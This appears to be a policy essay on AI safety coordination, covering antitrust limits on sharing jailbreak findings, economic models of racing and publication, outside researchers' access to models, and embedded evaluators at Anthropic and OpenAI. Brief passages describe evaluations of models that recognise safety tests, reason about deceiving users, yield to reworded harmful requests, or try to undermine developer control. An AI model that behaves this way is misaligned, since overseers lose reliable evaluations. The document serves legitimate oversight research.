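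Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is unlikely to harm customers. In 2014, US competition authorities advised companies that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, but they did not say the same of sensitive business information, such as prices. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, says this exception has made AI companies cautious. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to ArcaMax. But not every AI safety finding concerns a cyber threat. For example, a company might find that its unreleased model can help design a biological virus, and reporting this might reveal to competitors what the model can do and when it will go on sale.

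Companies can ask the authorities in advance whether a plan is lawful, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. A jailbreak may be out of date by then. Just Security uses distillation as an example of how fear of antitrust law prevents useful cooperation, though Bloomberg's report shows that some cooperation happened anyway. Acting together may be the harder step, since companies that agree to cut off the same customer could be accused of an illegal boycott.

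In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a narrow remedy, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the bill would protect AI companies that share information and coordinate defences against certain national security risks. Price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the protection would be an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security.

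The word "only" could cause trouble because companies that share information about distillation are protecting their income as well as national security. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would similarly have required companies to prove that they had acted "exclusively" for the permitted purpose. It also would not have permitted boycotts, so companies might still have hesitated to cut off a suspected copier together. Both proposals seem better suited to exchanging information than to acting on it jointly.

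Agreements to slow down AI development are a much harder case, because they would delay products that customers want. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally making such an agreement, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (an attempt to keep out new competitors), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse".

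Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Most thought official guidance would help, ideally with prompt answers about specific plans. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so this is only a rough indication of expert opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller points to several existing routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. He believes existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests.

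Antitrust law is a poor excuse for keeping an ordinary safety finding secret, because a company can publish it without making an agreement with anyone. The law matters more when a finding is too dangerous to publish, because a company that wants to warn its competitors must then talk to them in private, and antitrust lawyers advise against that.

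## How rivalry and publication affect speed and risk

Companies that share every safety finding may still release dangerous models too soon. Testing a model and fixing any problems take time, and a company that spends longer on them than its competitors may lose its lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of frontier models, and the heads of several competitors soon supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking companies could slow down without a government making them.

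A company has two reasons not to slow down alone. Slowing down gives its competitors a better chance of taking the lead, and although it makes everyone safer, the company considers only the benefit to itself. Publishing research affects both reasons, since a company can't keep a lead that rests on methods everyone has. Publication could ease a race by leaving nothing to win, or intensify it by keeping the competitors close together.

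### What a month's delay costs one company

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to measure how much these two causes matter. In his model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing to devote to research that makes models more capable. More of this research shortens the period but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe.

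A catastrophe at any of the three companies wipes out all of them. Otherwise, every company is worth something at the end, and one also wins a prize, such as commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if one has not happened yet. If the monthly hazards over a period add up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 percent.

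| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of companies | 3 |
| *r* | Value lost when a payoff comes a month later | 0.25% |
| *κ* | Effect of a head start: each month multiplies a company's odds against a competitor by e^*κ* | 7.5% |
| *π* | The prize as a share of what all the companies are worth at the end, prize included | 0.5 |
| *V* | Total hazard avoided if every company arrives a month later | Depends on how fast they are going |

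Suppose each company ends up worth *B* without the prize, and the prize adds 3*B*. Three evenly matched companies each have a one in three chance of winning, so each has a stake worth 2*B*. If one of them arrives a month late, getting its money a month later costs it 0.25 percent of its stake. Its chance of winning also falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it about 0.05*B*, or 2.5 percent of its stake. The formula for this second percentage is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Altogether, the month costs the company 2.75 percent of its stake.

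In return, the danger falls. Only one of the three companies has slowed down, so the hazard avoided is *V*/*N*. The other two are safer as well, but the company that slowed down gets nothing for that. It therefore accepts the delay only if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

If the three companies decided together, they would all arrive a month later and their odds would not change. The only downside would be waiting a month longer for their money, so they would accept the delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*, or 0.25 percent.

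A racing company thus demands 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay. Suppose a month's delay by all three companies would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 73 percent. This would reduce the hazard by about 7.7 percent, so each company would refuse to delay on its own, although together they would accept the delay for about a thirtieth of that reduction.

Of the 8.25 percent, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. Another 0.5 points come from ignoring the danger to the other two companies, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The last 0.25 points come from the loss caused by waiting, which remains even when the companies decide together.

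### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan applies these conditions to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The results in the table are his, except for the 37 months, which follows from his formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Share of computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
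|---|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Neither the contest nor companies' disregard for part of the danger produces such a fast race alone. When companies disregard part of the danger they add, removing the contest lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. But if each company already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest lowers the probability from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The causes reinforce each other because a company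 that ignores two thirds of the danger also gives three times as much weight to winning.

In the scenario, computing doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so a company that spends only 0.06 percent of its computing on research still progresses eventually. After the 69 months, computing has grown almost 2,900-fold, and 0.06 percent of it is about 1.7 times all the computing a company had at the start. The common rule therefore amounts to a near-halt for several years, while safety knowledge and chips accumulate. Investors might not keep paying for those chips if the models hardly improved. The rule that allows only 12 extra months is easier to imagine, but it leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47 percent.

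One cautious company reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its competitors reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The risk also rises with the number of companies. Two would choose a research share of 11 percent, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four would spend as much as they could on research, with an 81 percent chance.

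### Publishing every finding at once

Gan then supposes that every company publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them. He calls this open source, though it goes well beyond releasing a model with its code and data. All three companies would work from the same knowledge and reach each new ability at the same time.

This removes the contest, because a company that works harder moves its competitors forward as much as itself. It also removes the hazard externality. When one company cuts its research, it slows all three by a third as much as if they had all cut theirs. It loses a third of the usual cost of waiting and avoids a third of the usual hazard, so it accepts the delay if

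*V*/*N* ≥ *r*/*N*, or simply *V* ≥ *r*

That is the condition for a joint decision, so the companies would choose the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. Removing the contest alone would not be enough, because companies with separate, secret research would still slow down only once *V* reached *Nr*, or 0.75 percent.

Companies have little incentive to do work that competitors can use. Nelson saw this as a problem for basic research, but it makes companies careful when the research is dangerous to everyone.

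Gan assumes that shared research moves at the pace of the average company, so his model leaves out any speed the three companies might gain by pooling their findings. But his result is about the combined pace, so if pooling made research more productive, each company would do less of it. Outside the model, companies also do research to please paying customers. Gan leaves those payments out of the companies' goals. With that added motive, companies might not cut back, and publication would then speed up overall progress.

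### How real publication differs

Gan calls complete and immediate publication an ideal. A delay brings back part of the contest. Google DeepMind reportedly holds "strategic" papers for six months, and in Gan's formula a six-month head start would raise one of three equal companies' chance of the prize from 33 to 44 percent, though delaying one paper does not give a company a six-month lead overall. Any research that a company keeps out of the shared pool also gives it a private reason to hurry. Each company would gain by secretly holding something back, so publication is not self-enforcing.

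Even if all methods were fully published, companies could still compete in other ways, such as by trying to buy more chips than one another. This competition is missing from the model, in which all companies have the same amount of computing power and it grows at the same rate.

Gan leaves out foreign competitors. Suppose three American companies published everything and a Chinese company read it but published nothing. The Chinese company would always be at least level with them, and any discovery of its own would put it ahead. The American companies would then have a reason to race again, as a group. If they slowed down, the Chinese company would also slow down to the extent that it depended on their results, but the model doesn't show how strong that effect would be. A rule that had American companies share their findings only with each other would have to keep those findings from leaking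 abroad.

Gan had to fix safety effort in his model at 5 percent of computing, because the companies in it get nothing from serving customers and would otherwise move all the computing used to serve them into safety. When he raises every company's safety share to 25 percent, they spend the remaining 75 percent on capability research, up from 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

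Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models a single regulated company whose safety effort can vary. In this model, shifting computing from customers to safety early in the takeoff period cuts the probability from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any ability. So more safety work can help a lot even if nobody slows down, though the company in the model has no competitors.

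Most of the numbers are inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan then chose *κ* so that racing companies would spend exactly half their computing on capability research, so the 8.25 percent does not come from observing any company. He tests a 25 percent chance of catastrophe as well:

| | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard reduction a racing company demands for a month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
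| The same, as a multiple of what a joint decision requires | 33 | 6.9 |
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Average part of the difference due to the contest | 65% | 44% |

In the second scenario, racing is still much more dangerous than a common rule, but on average the contest is no longer the main reason. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* makes companies choose the assumed research share, because impatience and the hazard externality alone push them past it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not cover an 18-month takeoff, so they do not rule out his scenario, but many researchers probably hold views that his main calculation cannot represent.

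A less obvious assumption in the model is that waiting helps, because every month adds safety knowledge that protects all later AI models. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the time spent with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The argument for slower development therefore depends on the quality of the safety research that companies do in the extra time.

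### Knowing how far ahead a competitor is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore make up for being less capable by being less careful.

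Two other numbers matter. Capability varies between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is low, cutting safety makes more difference than skill. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing: at 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
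|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is known, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. If its lead is Δ, its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes less care when a competitor is close behind.

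Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, which is true compared with complete ignorance. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state, since they did not know how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their own models constantly and can compare them with others on public rankings, so they can hardly return to the first row. The choice is between the other two rows, and which is safer depends on the circumstances. In the right-hand column, where skill matters little and the teams are less hostile, knowing the competitor's capability makes disaster less likely. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

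### Openness about methods, progress and safety

A developer can reveal how capable a model is without showing competitors how to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore considers each kind of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

He worries most about sharing methods and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the developers, and more of them will be close to the frontier at the end of the race. Suppose an advanced system needs six more months of safety work once everything else is ready. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead can't. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

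Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else. He is less sure about openness on capabilities and expected progress, which helps governments and the public prepare but may also intensify the race, as in the model he built with Armstrong and Shulman. Openness about a developer's goals and plans should help, because competitors who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to hurry, which corresponds to lower enmity (*e*) in the model.

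His distinction between safety and capabilities research is harder to apply now than it may have seemed in 2017, because some techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, count as both.

Early openness adds little risk, because a method published ten years before the final stage would have spread by then even if it had been kept secret at first. Bostrom considers whether a project could start open and close later. The public would get the early benefits, but early openness would be a weak commitment to share the gains of advanced AI, because the developer could close the project just when those gains arrived. OpenAI moved from open to closed in roughly this way between its founding and GPT-4.

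Bostrom also sees a benefit in close competition, because it makes a small group less likely to capture all the gains of advanced AI. Gan's calculation counts only the companies' potential gains and losses, so it cannot be used to judge how much extra danger that benefit is worth.

### Why the models disagree

Gan and Bostrom both expect publication to bring companies closer together in capability. They disagree about the danger because only Gan's ideal case prevents any company from getting ahead again. If publication made two teams equally capable but either could still win by cutting safety, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues would put both the lead and the winner's safety level at zero. Disaster would then be certain, even though publication gives the safest outcome in Gan's model.

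Gan's own formula for the contest also suggests that being close together does not by itself make companies less eager to speed up. When three companies are level, gaining a month is worth 2.5 percent of its stake to each of them. When one company is a year ahead, gaining a month is worth about 2.1 percent to the leader and 2.3 percent to each of the others. Publishing just enough for the followers to catch up would therefore make all three slightly more eager to speed up. The effect is small with these numbers, far smaller than in the other model, but it is in the direction Bostrom feared.

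Fudenberg and Koh change a different assumption by letting firms watch each other and respond. Two firms can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Each firm can race or "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety does. If one firm sees the other start racing, it can race too.

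Whether this works depends on the danger. Let *α* be how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, *β* how fast it falls with the competitor's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The model summarises the danger of racing from a safe start in one number, the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = ½ | What the firms can sustain |
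|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, both firms can end up racing even though both would prefer to pace. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two level firms would each earn 0.40 if both paced and about 0.34 if both raced, in units of their starting profit. But against a competitor that always races, a firm that slowed down would give up its lead and gain only a short period of safety, so it races too.

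Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can race inside its own laboratory before anyone notices. If *g* is one half and a new ability stays hidden for six months, a firm can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its competitor responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is in the middle range, pacing survives only if this hidden period is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten it. Visibility makes no difference at the extremes, since firms race when the danger is very low and pace when it is very high.

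The four analyses differ in what becomes known, and in what a company can do with it:

| Source | What others learn | How a company can still get ahead | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Every capability finding, at once | It can't | Lower |
| Bostrom | Methods and code | More computing or data, or less safety | Higher late in the race |
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Less safety | Usually higher |
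| Fudenberg and Koh | How far each firm has advanced | Racing, but the competitor responds | Lower in the middle range |

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so knowing about a competitor can only help a team decide how much risk to take. If firms can react repeatedly, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, they can also use that knowledge to back up a threat. Repeated reactions seem closer to how an industry that releases new models every few months works, at least until one release decides the race. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety advances by itself, and a real company could respond to bad news about a competitor by cutting its tests.

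On balance, these models support disclosing progress more than publishing frontier methods. A company can reveal how capable its unreleased systems are without helping anyone catch up, and its competitors then have less reason to fear that it is secretly racing ahead. Publishing methods partially or late could leave companies nearly level, with much still to win. Nobody has tested either effect on real companies, so this conclusion rests on a judgment about which assumptions are more realistic.

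### When cooperation is stable

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three OpenAI researchers at the time, reduces the problem to two companies. Each can cooperate, by investing enough in safety, or not. Let *a* be a company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the other one does, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

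*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

With illustrative payoffs of *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4, the company needs to be more than 67 percent sure that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. If the payoff from cooperating alone rises to *b* = 2, the threshold falls to 50 percent. But if the payoff from exploiting a careful competitor is *c* = 12, the company does better in a single round by not cooperating, however sure it is that the other will.

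Cooperation therefore becomes more likely with more trust, a larger shared gain, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for exploiting others, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. Publication can make cooperation more or less likely. Evidence that a company is testing its models raises *p*. Shared methods keep competitors close, so a small gain in speed is enough to take the lead, which raises the reward for cutting corners.

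Repeated dealings help companies cooperate on safety, since a company that cheats can expect others to retaliate. This works less well if AI progress becomes so fast that a single lead is decisive. Companies must also be able to tell what counts as cheating, and "enough investment in safety" is much vaguer than a price or a speed limit. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, and to assist it instead. The promise was meant to reduce the loss from coming second, but its conditions are also vague, leaving OpenAI to decide whether a competitor qualified.

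Outside pressure can change the payoffs too. Drug companies also profit from being early, but regulation, lawsuits and customers limit how far they can cut safety. The race may also be less intense than the models assume, because companies that enter a market later often do better by learning from the pioneers. In Gan's model, making a head start half as decisive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. But Zuckerberg called a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", which suggests that at least one chief executive thinks even a short lead matters. With Gan's original numbers, a two-month lead would raise a company's chance of winning the prize against two otherwise equal rivals only from 33 to 37 percent.

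In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies voluntarily agreed to safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much by hurrying. The audits could make development safer if they lead companies to put more effort into safety. They could also make safety research more productive, but in his calculations companies then race faster, which cancels about a quarter to a third of that gain.

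The prediction follows almost directly from the assumption that audits do not affect what competitors know. If audits revealed hidden progress, Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that they could help companies pace each other, but the accord does not require anyone to publish the results. Checking the prediction would require figures on how companies divide their computing. One frontier company's 2026 accounts, which Gan cites in his companion paper, show that at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The scenario assumes 55 percent for capability and safety research together. Accounts that reported capability and safety research separately, published before and after the accord, would show whether the companies had slowed down or only added auditors.

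## What independent researchers can examine

The access a developer grants limits what an auditor can learn about a model. This access ranges from an ordinary chatbot account to working on site at the company.

Anyone can test the public product. It includes hidden instructions, filters and memory as well as the model, so testing it best shows what users see. But a person typing questions by hand will usually miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, someone who tries 100 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Using a program to send 30,000 requests through a paid API raises the chance to 95 percent. A program can also keep to one version of the model and change one word of a prompt at a time.

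Some researchers get extra permissions, such as relaxed safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning or early access to a new version, but they still see only text. To study the activity inside a model, meaning the numbers it computes between question and answer, they need the weights or a tool through which the developer supplies those numbers. With the weights, they can also change the activity. For example, if a model does well on a safety test, they can look for internal signs that it has recognised the test, suppress them and run the test again.

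To learn how a model acquired its tendencies, researchers need training records or access to the people who trained it, because the weights do not show this. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
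| Public product | Does the chatbot give a distressed teenager dangerous advice? | Did the model or a filter cause the failure? |
| Paid API | How often does rewording a harmful request get past the refusal? | What would the model do without its safeguards? |
| API with added permissions | Does the model's written reasoning mention deceiving the user? | Does that reasoning reflect what happens inside the model? |
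| Weights | Does the model behave worse when researchers suppress its internal signs of being tested? | Which part of training produced the behaviour? |
| Training records or staff-like access | Did training reward the behaviour, and did it appear in-house? | Did the company hold back contrary evidence? |

Researchers who are freer to experiment on a model and publish their findings may have less access to information about its training. For example, someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run any experiment on it and publish the result, but can learn less about its training than an evaluator inside Anthropic can learn about Claude's.

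Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company before release. The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which tests of the finished model don't cover. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do this inside companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But it can point to a 2026 incident, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that arose much earlier in development.

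### Research that depends on closed models

Many researchers have no better access to a model than a paid API, and the provider can change or withdraw the model behind it. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how much research on language processing relies on such models. They downloaded all 74,029 papers from 2018 onwards in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of the field's research, as it stood on June 24, 2026. They used a language model to list every model that each paper used, then looked up the official retirement dates for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They checked 425 of the listed models by hand and found the list 94.6 percent accurate. A second language model's results matched the first's 96.7 percent of the time.

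They found that 20,575 papers, or 27.8 percent, used at least one closed model from the three companies. Among papers from 2023 onwards the share was 47.8 percent. OpenAI's models appeared in 95 percent of the 20,575 papers, so some of what the field believes about language models in general may be true only of OpenAI's. Many of the models are already on their way out:

| Status in June 2026 | Papers | Share of the 20,575 |
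|---|---|---|
| Used at least one model that its provider had marked for retirement or retired | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Used at least one model that its provider had shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Provider had shut down every closed model the paper used | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The second row is less serious than it sounds because most of those papers also used a closed model that apparently still ran, so other researchers could repeat that part of the work. Dong and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because 28 percent of mentions were too vague to match with a retirement date. But they may have overstated the loss elsewhere. Only 14 percent of mentions gave an exact version, and for most of the others they used the retirement date of a whole family, such as GPT-4, even though one version may have stayed available longer than the rest.

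Suppose a paper reports that a model refused 92 percent of harmful requests. The provider then shuts that model down, and a second team finds that its successor refuses 80 percent. The team cannot tell whether the first result was wrong or the new model is worse. Saved answers from the old model would let the team check how the first researchers graded them, but the team could not ask the old model new questions. The same problem can arise while a model is still on sale, if the provider updates it without changing its name. Florian Angermeir and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of 85 software studies that relied on OpenAI's models, according to Dong and colleagues, but withdrawn models were one of several causes.

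Dong and colleagues want researchers to report the exact model version they used and how others can check the result once that version is no longer available. Researchers could, for instance, publish the model's raw answers or repeat the experiment on an open-weight model. Many already use both proprietary and open-weight models. But models with seven or eight billion weights account for 44 percent of the open-weight models whose size the study could establish, and results from models this small may not apply to a frontier model.

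Paid APIs also have the advantage that users don't need expensive hardware. In the study, a country's use of open-weight models rose with its wealth, while its use of closed models was much more weakly correlated with wealth. Releasing the weights of a very large model would do little for a university that cannot run it.

### Evidence from genes and mice

This evidence shows that researchers depend on closed models, but it does not show that restricting access reduces what they discover. Nobody has tested that experimentally in AI. Two studies in biology come closer to an experiment, because the restrictions they examined ended for reasons that had little to do with how promising the research was.

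In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the publicly funded Human Genome Project reached them. Celera charged companies for its data and did not let users pass it on. Its control over each gene's data ended when the public project sequenced that gene, within about two years.

Because Celera's genes might have been less interesting than others, Williams compared them with genes that the public project had sequenced in the same year, and also followed individual genes before and after they became public. She found that Celera's terms reduced later research and the development of products such as genetic tests by about 20 to 30 percent. Research and development on these genes still lagged years after anyone could use them freely. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) later found no comparable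 effect from gene patents on average. One possible reason is that patent holders have to disclose what their patents cover. If so, the terms of access matter more than ownership itself.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Fiona Murray and colleagues, 2016) studied the opposite change. DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice, including one prone to cancer. Its terms made it hard for laboratories to share the mice, and it wanted part of the income from later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated much easier terms for academics. Murray and colleagues counted how often later papers cited the original paper on each mouse, before and after the agreements, and made the same comparison for engineered mice that the agreements did not cover.

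Citations of the mice that became easier to use rose relative to citations of the others. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not worked with those mice before, and their papers covered a wider range of subjects. Easier access did not reduce the number of new mice scientists created.

Like a gene sequence or a breeding line, an AI model is a research tool that many people could use, but its owner sets the terms. Williams's estimate includes researchers who may have switched to other genes, so the loss to biology as a whole was probably smaller than 20 to 30 percent. Switching is a bigger problem for AI safety. If researchers study Llama because they cannot inspect Claude's internals, they may publish just as many papers, but fewer people will have examined the model that the public is using.

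The cases differ in other respects. Anyone with a payment card can query most closed models, which is easier than negotiating with DuPont, so less research may be lost on questions that an API can answer. But no outsider can recreate GPT-4's weights, whereas the public project could sequence Celera's genes for itself. Most of the people who engineered the mice were academics who wanted citations, while frontier developers have to recover large training costs. Published weights can also help attackers, a risk that hardly arose with the mice. The 20 to 30 percent figure should therefore not be applied to AI. The finding about newcomers seems more likely to transfer, because many kinds of failure in a general-purpose model will come to light only when someone asks an unusual question.

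### Account bans and legal risk

Researchers who use an ordinary account also have to accept the provider's terms of service. These commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or produce harmful material, which is what someone testing for jailbreaks has to do. A large automated test can also look like an attempt at distillation. Around the start of 2024, Midjourney suspended the account of Reid Southen, a film artist who had shown that its image generator could produce near-copies of film scenes.

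A ban can end a project, and researchers in the United States may also worry about a law against unauthorised access to computers. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under that law. But companies can still sue, and testing a model for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and others, proposed that companies make two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting flaws responsibly and protecting users' privacy. The other would protect researchers' accounts, for instance by letting universities vouch for them or giving them a fair appeal. These promises would make it less risky for researchers to use the access anyone can already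 buy, but would not give them any new information.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that both governments and developers create safe harbours, but only for people who follow established good practice. It also recommends avoiding a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. Such conditions make it harder for a criminal to pose as a researcher. But if only recognised auditors can meet them, they will exclude newcomers, who contributed so much in the mouse study.

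### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee level" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* notes that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

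A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal tools and systems, nearly as Anthropic's risk team uses them | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
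| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can disclose this | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information, and Transluce can disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions |
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
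| Resources | Anthropic provides equipment and office space | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides equipment, office space and computing |

The rule about in-house models is a serious limit, since competitors and the public cannot see how those models are progressing. Transluce will have access to at least one of them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

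Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether training encourages this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

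METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, where METR can set its own priorities. Goodfire will study models' internal activity mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, a role Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. That assessment seems right for now, although Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

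Anthropic's written terms are better, but even they leave readers with little evidence to check. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

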